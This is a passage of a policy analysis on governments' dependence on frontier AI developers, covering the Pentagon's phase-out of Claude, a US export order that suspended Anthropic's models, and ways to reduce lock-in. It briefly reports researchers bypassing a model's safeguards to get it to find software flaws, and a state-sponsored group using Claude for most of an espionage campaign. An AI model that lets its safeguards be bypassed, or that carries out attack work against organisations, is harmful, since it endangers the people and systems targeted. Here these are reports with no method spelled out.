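Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the 180-day removal order in March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS's source said the military mainly used Claude to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them. The order's scope does not mean that Claude controlled any weapons. Davies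 could grant exemptions but would consider them only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative".

Claude's most important installation was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and ranking targets. *Washington Post* sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran after the ban, and CBS's sources agreed. The military's own memo called the product "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Yet on 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

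The deadline then slipped twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's first memo moved the date to 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The second memo was almost identical to the first, but Davies dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk, presumably because a judge in California had suspended one of the designations a week earlier.

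Much of the delay was administrative. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense noted that contractors might struggle even to identify every use, since they often cannot tell which of their software suppliers use Claude.

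In late August, Michael said that "over 90%" of Anthropic's software was gone (Harici, *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*). Two weeks later, his figure for classified work was still only "about 90%", though he told reporters that the Maven work had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Either the last tenth was hard to remove or the two figures measured different things. On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models, which customers can download and run without the developer (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

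Both men had reason to describe the change as painless, since Michael was responsible for it and Palantir sells the system where much of it happened. But the replacement seems to have been faster than some experts expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, had said that recertifying other systems for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, and the Maven work apparently took less than six. Saunders also warned of a "substantial productivity penalty". Parameter, a minor news site that quoted him, reported that some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude used to do, and that losing Claude Code had frustrated the Pentagon's programmers.

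Staff had mixed opinions of the replacements. Michael said that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. But another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect a model to their inbox. Those limits would have restricted Claude too, so the comparison shows that the way an agency installs a model can make it much less useful, whichever supplier it comes from, rather than that the new models are worse.

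### How much the removal proves

The Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded model in about seven months, during a war, which is good evidence that a large buyer can sometimes leave a frontier developer. But none of the officials' accounts includes the cost, so they do not show whether the switch would have passed the lock-in test. The Pentagon did not switch to save money, and an agency that had to justify the expense to its budget office might have stayed.

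The Pentagon also had advantages that other buyers might lack. It already had agreements with Anthropic's three main rivals, and it could order its contractors to cooperate. Anthropic also cooperated. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Amodei said in March it was a priority not to deprive troops of the tools they needed. A supplier that went bankrupt, or withdrew its model in the first week of a war, would test the Pentagon's dependence more severely.

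The government's motives make the timetable harder to interpret, because a deadline that serves as a threat is a poor estimate of how long the engineering takes. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had been threatening since mid-February to cut Anthropic off in order to win a contract dispute. In March, Judge Rita Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). If Anthropic had given in during April, the Pentagon would probably have stopped the removal, and Pentagon staff must have known this when they decided how quickly to start.

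Goodwin and Salem take the six-month phase-out as a sign that the government was applying pressure and had no genuine security concern. The inference is weak, because an army that feared a product would still need time to remove it if troops were relying on it, and Goodwin and Salem themselves describe how widely Claude had spread.

The Pentagon still depended on its other suppliers after replacing Claude. Maven belongs to Palantir, and Sankar said the ability to switch between models was driving his company's commercial growth. A customer that can easily change models inside Palantir's platform depends less on any one developer but may find Palantir harder to leave.

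The Pentagon also did not test whether it could manage without frontier models altogether, and switching from one model to another does not reduce its dependence on them. Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Sankar was promoting his own product, but even if he exaggerated the saving tenfold, the military could not return to the old method without many more planners.

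### What governments spend and what developers need

Published figures for federal AI spending can mislead because they often add up contract ceilings rather than payments. The four developers' awards of July 2025, for example, have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon may have paid much less. Parameter put Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, but that money goes first to Palantir, and an unknown part of it pays for models. Counting contracts described as "AI" would miss models included in ordinary office software.

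NetChoice estimated that a 5% improvement in price and performance would save the government up to $750 million a year, which implies that it spends about $15 billion a year on software. If all four developers' agreements ran for two years, as Anthropic's was meant to, even their full value would come to $400 million a year, or less than 3% of that spending. NetChoice also found that Microsoft and Oracle had received 25 to 30% of their contracts without meaningful competition. These figures come from an advocate and cover software in general, but they suggest that the government had trouble making its suppliers compete long before it started buying frontier models.

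Developers apparently earn only a small part of their revenue directly from governments. The exact share is hard to establish because a sale through Palantir or Amazon may look like any other commercial sale. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 5% of the 2026 revenue that the company thought the government's measures put at risk. Most of the remaining at-risk revenue came from other customers, whom the government could influence.

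A government has more leverage over a developer than an ordinary customer does, even when its orders are small. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else, but a government can also bar its contractors from using the product, withhold security clearances that the developer needs for other work, or try to compel supply. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who also sits on President Trump's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer with customers worldwide could lose far more from an export ban than from losing every federal contract.

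The threat is less predictable because different parts of the government want different things, so a developer can satisfy one department and still lose its business with another. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk.

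### Whether AI suppliers weaken the civil service

Goodwin and Salem worry more about accountability than price. They argue that handing agency work to commercial AI systems weakens the career civil service, which can act as a check on political leaders.

They argue that agencies buy AI to provide something like judgement, whereas a tank or a spreadsheet leaves decisions to the person using it. People tend to accept an AI system's recommendations even when they know it may be wrong, and over time the system can take over a whole process. Policy then depends partly on how the system is configured, which agencies decide through purchasing, a process that political appointees can easily dominate. When an agency makes a formal rule, it has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, and it relies on career staff to do the work. If agencies set policy by purchasing AI instead, those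 staff would lose influence over it and might no longer be able to notice illegal activity.

Their main example of the civil service as a check is the official whose disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. That case is not typical. *Secrecy Surrogates*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, calls the episode notable for its uniqueness, "given how infrequently the whistleblowing process works as intended". If the check seldom worked before AI, losing it to AI would matter less. But officials also restrain their superiors in less dramatic ways, such as by asking for a legal opinion or refusing to sign a form, and an automated process might remove many of those opportunities.

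The argument is weaker on what causes the decline. In 2025, political decisions removed many career staff without any need for a frontier model. In Tech Policy Press' *DOGE and the United States of AI*, a privacy specialist at the American Civil Liberties Union said the administration had replaced officials with loyalists who would approve access to data. (DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk.) The specialist added that courts were ordering agencies to reinstate some of the dismissed staff.

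AI may still have made those cuts easier to consider. Thomas Shedd, who ran technology services at GSA, told his new team that a smaller government would still have "a ton of programs that need to exist", which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* quotes him from a recording. His remarks support a narrower version of Goodwin and Salem's claim, in which leaders who already want fewer civil servants find it easier to dismiss them because software might do the work. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, argue that a different administration could use the same technology for better ends. For instance, an agency could use a model to clear routine claims and give its caseworkers more time for disputed ones.

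Government purchasing is also more open than Goodwin and Salem describe, at least at civilian agencies. GSA took public comments on its AI clause and changed the text in response. Their description fits the Pentagon much better, since its contracts are largely secret.

Goodwin and Salem also credit Anthropic's resolve, in the absence of legal limits or oversight, with preventing the Pentagon from using AI for autonomous weapons. That overstates the company's role, since it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and other developers soon took over the work on looser terms. But this makes their worry about oversight more serious. If the government can soon replace a supplier that refuses, someone inside the government has to be able to recognise misuse and object to it.

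Their evidence consists of examples rather than comparisons of agencies before and after they adopted AI. A good test would measure how often career staff overrule an AI system, and whether they do so less as they get used to it or as their numbers fall. For now, it seems likely that reliance on AI can weaken the civil service where leaders also cut staff or exclude them from decisions about the system. More competition between developers would not solve that problem. An agency with several models but nobody qualified to question their answers could switch suppliers easily, but it would still have to rely on each supplier's claims about how well its model worked.

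## Governments that rely on another country's developers

The Pentagon set its own deadline for replacing Claude and could extend it when the work ran late. A British ministry or a NATO headquarters that uses an American model might not control its deadline, because the US government can order the developer to stop serving foreigners even when the developer and its customer are on good terms. This power adds to revocation risk, the risk that a developer, or the state that governs it, withdraws access to a model.

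### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either version. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

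*License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

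The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several older and rival models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered the problem much more serious and said the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By either account, no allied government had done anything to provoke the order.

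### How Washington can restrict access

The Commerce Department did not publish a legal basis for its order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to cut off access to a working model.

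The export rules may not cover foreign use of Fable. When a Danish official asks it a question, the model's weights stay on the servers and only text crosses the border. The US had not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could classify the model's most dangerous answers as controlled technology, but it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the cut-off. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of asking a court to decide whether the rules applied.

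An ally might try to avoid the problem by running a copy of the model on its own servers. Sending weights abroad is the clearest kind of export, so the US could block the first delivery more easily. But once the copy was running in, say, a British data centre, the US could not easily stop it.

The US government can also make informal requests of developers. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration got OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Developers will find such requests hard to refuse after seeing the Commerce Department shut down a rival's product in one evening. *Locked in*, a November 2026 paper from the London think tank IPPR, states that the US also asked developers to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute. If that is right, even the ally with the closest technical ties to American developers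 cannot count on early access. Informal requests are also harder for allies to contest than orders, since an ally may never see what the US government asked for.

A third restriction comes from the developer. Anthropic had already limited an earlier version of Mythos to a few dozen organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that most were American companies, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, and that European banks and governments could not use it to test their defences. Anthropic had a good safety reason for a small release, but the White House also had concerns, and outsiders could not easily tell who had decided which organisations got access. By July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decided which allies used the most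 capable hacking models.

The June order interrupted talks over giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. ENISA would have been the first user outside the United States and Britain, The Next Web (2026) reported. The agency was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The three-month delay matters because Mythos finds weaknesses in software that Europeans already use.

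The last way the American government could cut off access is by giving an order to a cloud company. In June, customers who rented Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost it, but only because Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Putting the servers in Frankfurt would not prevent an order to the cloud company itself, because American law binds the company that operates them. A 2018 statute, the CLOUD Act, already lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad. No such order against an ally's AI service has become public. The nearest case is from 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.

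Some Europeans called the June order a "kill switch". Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown, because a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its most profitable companies. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also rejects the idea that the order deliberately targeted Europe. They are probably right about the motive, but that is limited comfort. A government under deliberate pressure can offer a concession, but in June the allies were bystanders, and no concession from them would have fixed a filter in San Francisco.

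### The case for negotiated access

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey make the fullest case for treating the revocation of access to frontier models as a national security risk. They argue that these models are becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that a foreign government can take them away.

In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it over eighteen months, at about £65 an attempt. In a 2025 espionage campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. AI has also helped defenders. A Google system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers could exploit it. If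 a country lost access to another country's models, its defenders might be hurt more than attackers, who can keep using stolen or ordinary accounts and models they have already downloaded.

This step is the weaker of the two. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful attacks still exploit unpatched systems and poor passwords, and that much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one developer's account of how someone misused its model. They conclude that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection from basic security than from training a model.

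The second step rests mainly on June, which the paper admits is a single case. The paper adds that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. A government that changes suppliers would therefore remain under American jurisdiction or move to Chinese jurisdiction. The paper also notes that Washington can restore access selectively. It might ask an ally to limit its dealings with China in return, as it did with the United Arab Emirates when the two countries agreed on a large AI campus.

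They want allied governments to negotiate standing assurances from the US, like those that protect supplies of energy or military equipment:

- published criteria for any restriction
- consultation before it takes effect
- exemptions for allies
- remedies if the US breaks its word

They would also have developers keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of power grids or hospitals when everyone else loses it. This part looks practical, because Anthropic could have left a few hundred accounts running if both governments had approved the list in advance, even though it could not sort millions of customers by nationality in an evening.

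Governments may not believe assurances of access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these models to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Despite decades of alliance with the US, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. They write that assurances "are never fully credible", which is a problem for a proposal to negotiate them. Their answer is to tie access to things the US needs, such as the leading-edge chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

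Europe has tried and failed to secure guaranteed access to American AI. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that France first obtained informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington with guaranteed access to chips and models as his top request, and came back without it. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron had explored giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). By October, Europe still had no guarantee. It had used its leverage to keep control of its own exports, which was perhaps the better bargain, and could not use that leverage again to secure access.

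### Britain's three memoranda

Britain has written agreements with three developers. The first is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Amodei and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed that February. It covers supply chains for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and data from Anthropic on how people use its models at work.

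The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July 2025. The two sides agreed to improve their understanding of models' capabilities and security risks, work that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. They also agreed to explore investment in British data centres and uses of AI in public services, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership*, which criticised the deal.

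The most specific promise is in the UK government's December 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, in which the company agrees to give the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months. DeepMind began in London and is still based there, but the agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

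All three memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. The government kept its own freedom too, since the Anthropic and OpenAI texts specify that they do not affect future purchasing decisions. Some work has followed, including a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, that Anthropic announced in January 2026 to help people looking for jobs. British organisations also got access to Mythos before the EU did, although the institute had been testing Anthropic's models before the memorandum and might have had access anyway.

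When the Commerce Department acted in June, British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else. A binding contract would not have prevented this. Even if Anthropic had promised Britain thirty days' notice of any withdrawal, it would have had to obey an American order that allowed it 90 minutes, and Britain could at best have claimed compensation. The memoranda may help Britain learn about new models and attract investment, but only the US government, which signed none of them, can protect it from revocation. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly call Britain's remaining exposure "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical".

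### NATO's Maven and France's Mistral

NATO accepted a similar dependence in its military headquarters. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reported that the alliance bought the system without a competition and in six months, one of its fastest purchases ever. NATO did not disclose the price. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the deal came during disputes over tariffs and Ukraine.

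NATO had sound reasons to choose the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and installed. Nine NATO countries already used Maven in operations, and American commands relied on it, so allied staff could work from the same data. The system has since spread through the alliance's headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes staff in Norway learning to use it in exercises.

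NATO depends on Palantir, on whichever developers supply the language models inside Maven, and on the American government that regulates them all. The Pentagon could order Palantir to replace Claude in the Pentagon's own version of Maven, but NATO has no comparable power over an American company. Most of the replacements Palantir named were also American.

The United States would have little reason to cut off NATO's access to a planning system in an ordinary crisis, because American officers hold senior posts in the same headquarters and would lose the system too. The danger is greatest if the United States and its allies are in dispute, or if Europeans have to act without American support, which is also when European generals would find the system hardest to replace.

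France chose a domestic supplier, the Paris developer Mistral. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The US Commerce Department cannot order Mistral to withdraw a model from French servers the way it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The ministry and the company will settle any disagreement about a use under French law.

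Mistral's models are weaker than those of the leading American developers, so French officers may have to do without capabilities that their American colleagues have. The difference might be small for summarising reports or translating intercepted messages, but it could be large for finding new flaws in software, where Mythos stood out. Using Mistral also doesn't make France fully independent of the US, because Mistral trains and runs its models on American-designed chips, and the US has restricted exports of those for years.

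### Whether Europe should build its own capacity

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, discussed the June order in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) and called Europe's reliance on American technology "something that we have always known, but never really felt". Europe's main response, which began before the shutdown, is to build computing centres that the EU calls gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a plan for four or five, each with about 100,000 specialised chips. In November 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a larger figure of seven centres for about €30 billion, or roughly €4.3 billion each, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

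Except for that price, the figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who stress that such costs are uncertain.

| Facility | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol | About 5 megawatts | – |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 chips | About €4.3 billion |
| A typical frontier training cluster in 2026 | 100,000 chips, 130–180 megawatts | $3–5 billion |
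| Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company | About 550,000 chips, with a planned path to a million | – |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | 1,000 megawatts | Nearly $40 billion |

Each gigafactory would be large by 2026 standards, but five of them together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 already has, and they will not open in 2026. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

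Europe as a whole could afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, less than the price of one gigafactory. But Europe would have to keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier, and the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, depending on the period measured. If a run cost $2 billion in 2027 and that growth continued, a frontier run in 2030 would cost between $28 billion and $86 billion. Growth may slow as electricity and capital run short, but Europe would still need researchers who know how to do the work, and American developers pay them extremely well.

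A country needs much less computing power to build its own model if it is willing to stay behind the frontier. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so waiting a year cuts it by almost two-thirds. Britain seems to have accepted this trade-off. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and British firms are building a national model on Isambard-AI, but the government does not claim in its official plans that Britain will match the frontier.

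How useful a lagging model is depends on the job. If a cut-off like June's happened every two years, a government would lose access to its best model less than 3% of the time. A ministry that uses the model to draft letters could tolerate that or switch to an older one. Cyber defenders would be worse off, because the US government is most likely to restrict a model that has a new and dangerous ability. That is also when defenders most need to know what attackers may soon be able to do.

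For most governments, running models matters more than training them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled computers for the most sensitive public work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which even a small state could consider. These computers could run open-weight models or licensed copies if the country lost access to foreign developers' services, though they would not provide the newest abilities. The gigafactories could also do this, and they are easier to justify as a reserve than as an attempt to overtake American developers.

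Even with its own data centres, Europe would still import the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that governments which build national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly move their dependence to another layer of American technology. The agency using the model would still be better off. A ban on chip exports would stop it from expanding or replacing worn-out machines, but the effects would build gradually, perhaps over several years, whereas Fable's customers lost their model in an evening.

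## Ways to reduce dependence and what they cost

A public computing centre takes years to build, and most agencies will never own one. They can protect themselves more cheaply by buying from several developers, designing systems that work with any of those developers' models, negotiating contract terms that keep a service running, or keeping a downloaded model as a backup. Governments can also hire more engineers, and some could in theory train frontier models together.

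### Several suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Spending would reach that ceiling only if the Pentagon used all its contract options (Breaking Defense, 2025). At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov listed only about $2 million committed to OpenAI's agreement, though such databases can miss classified or recent orders. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had four suppliers under contract but only one on its classified networks.

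On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its secret and top-secret networks. In the announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Emil Michael told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

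The list added no new developer of leading closed models. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) had such models, and all three already had awards from 2025. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth why he had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) in May that some of the companies were on contract while others were still settling the details.

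The Pentagon was also slow to add suppliers to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. It launched the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that other models would soon follow. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months. But the Pentagon didn't add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The platform offered only one developer's models for almost nine months, including most of the time the Pentagon spent removing Claude from its other systems.

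A second supplier is expensive for a small agency, which has to pay for another security review even if nobody ever uses the standby model, and has few users to spread that cost over. Someone also has to test both models whenever either developer releases a new version.

Using several suppliers has some benefit even if the agency never loses one. Michael told reporters that a sole supplier might fall behind the frontier. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, told DefenseScoop that staff who can compare several models' answers learn faster that the models work differently and where each one is weak.

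#### When both suppliers fail at once

Suppose an agency has two suppliers and a 5% chance of losing each of them in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, which is about once in 400 years.

Now suppose that a fifth of each supplier's risk comes from an event that would take out both, so there is a 1% chance of a shared loss. In years without such an event, each supplier has a separate 4.04% chance of failing, which brings its total risk back to 5%. The chance of losing both is then:

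1% + 99% × 4.04% × 4.04% ≈ 1.16%

With a shared weakness, the agency would lose both suppliers about once in 86 years, more than four times as often as if their failures were independent, even though each supplier is just as reliable. Adding suppliers with the same weakness barely helps, because even with eight of them the annual chance of losing them all is still about 1%. Halving the shared risk while keeping only two suppliers would do more, cutting the annual chance of losing both to 0.70%. Shared failures are also worse because the agency loses both suppliers at once, while two independent failures in one year might be months apart, which gives it time to recover from the first.

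Nobody knows the real percentages, but the shared causes of failure are easy to find, including reliance on the same cloud company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows its models to run only in "cloud networks". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how heavily OpenAI relies on Microsoft's computers and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. If an agency gets two models through the same cloud company, one outage can cut off access to both.

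Developers also all depend on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that for many steps in making AI hardware, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, at least six manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. A chip shortage would not stop a model that is already running, but it could leave every developer short of capacity at the same time.

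A policy dispute could also spread from one developer to the next. OpenAI says it is still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work, so it could have a dispute much like Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same terms as its own. Common terms are fairer and easier to manage, but they make a dispute over one clause more likely to involve every supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former officials of both parties warned that the court's ruling on Anthropic will "threaten all defense contractors".

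An agency choosing a second supplier should consider what could make both suppliers unavailable at once. A slightly weaker model on a different cloud may protect the agency better than the second-best model on the cloud its first supplier uses.

### A system that can change models

A second supplier is little use to an agency whose software works with only one model. Wei and Shu propose a design that would let armed forces replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. They want the state to keep what they call "decision sovereignty", the power to decide which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when versions change, what the system refuses to do, what it records, and who approves the final action.

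Their design has six layers. Suppose a military headquarters wants to know whether an enemy is storing missiles in a particular warehouse.

1. The input and provenance layer labels each satellite image and field report with its source, its reliability and any known uncertainty.
2. In the analytical model layer, one or more models study the material and produce a summary or a list of possible explanations. These models can come from different developers or from the government.
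3. The sovereign orchestration layer is software under the state's control. It picks the model for each task, converts the answers into a common format, and turns to a fallback if a model is unavailable or its confidence is too low.
4. The constraint and review layer applies the state's own rules. It might send any answer about a building near a school to a second analyst.
5. The authorization layer prevents a strike, or any other serious action, until a designated person or body approves it.
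6. The audit and rollback layer records the model, its version, the prompt, the rules that applied and any human changes, and lets the headquarters return quickly to an earlier version.

Commercial developers supply only the second layer. If one withdrew its model, the headquarters would connect another and keep its own rules, records and chain of approval. Wei and Shu would judge a system by whether the mission could continue after a supplier left, changed its policy or failed a certification. They also want planners to decide in advance how staff will work if no suitable model is available. A system that shuts down in that case is safer than one that carries on without checks, but it may leave an officer with no system to use.

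The design could also help alliances such as NATO, because members would not all have to trust the same developer. French forces could use Mistral's models and American forces OpenAI's, as long as both systems labelled sources, recorded decisions and requested human approval in compatible ways.

Nobody has tested any of this, and Wei and Shu acknowledge that researchers still need ways to measure how well a system works after a change of supplier, whether its rules stay stable and whether its records are complete. They also leave open how the design would perform under jammed communications, deliberate deception or the loss of a cloud service, all of which are likely in a war. Because they keep some methods secret, outsiders cannot build and check their exact system.

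The common format is probably harder than it sounds, because two models can both give their answers 80% confidence when one is right eight times out of ten and the other only six. If the headquarters set its threshold for the first model, it would accept too many of the second model's mistakes. Switching the software might take only minutes, but staff would first have to test the new model and reset the thresholds.

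The state's control over refusals is also limited, because the constraint layer can block an answer that a model gives but can't make the model give one it has learned to refuse. The headquarters would then need another model that would do the task, so the design works only if the government also has several suppliers or a model of its own.

The Pentagon apparently took less than six months to replace Claude in Maven. This is the nearest thing to a test, and it suggests that a layer between the users and the models makes replacement much easier. But Palantir owned that layer. A government that wants its own has to employ people who can build and run it, or it will depend on an integrator like Palantir instead of the model developer.

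### Contract terms that keep a service running

Wei and Shu use the term "version drift" for the changes a supplier's updates can cause in a system's answers, its errors and the tasks it will carry out, even when the new version is better overall. An agency can limit this with a few terms in its order.

The most useful right is to stay on a fixed version until the agency has tested and accepted the next one. With it, the benefits office whose assistant started counting claimants' cars as savings could have caught the fault before anyone received a wrong decision. A right to roll back to the previous version would have stopped the errors the afternoon a caseworker noticed them, while letting her colleagues keep using the assistant.

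Developers have reason to resist these terms because each old version takes up servers they could use for a newer one. They may charge extra or offer a fixed version for only six months. The agency also misses improvements and keeps any weakness in the old version. If hackers find a way around its safeguards, the developer needs permission to make an urgent change, but a loosely worded exception for urgent changes could cover almost any update. The agency could limit the exception to security faults and require the developer to give immediate notice describing the change.

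For ordinary updates, the agency needs advance notice and needs both versions to keep running while staff test the new one. The seven-day reporting rule in GSA's clause is not enough, because an agency may already have a problem by the time it learns of it.

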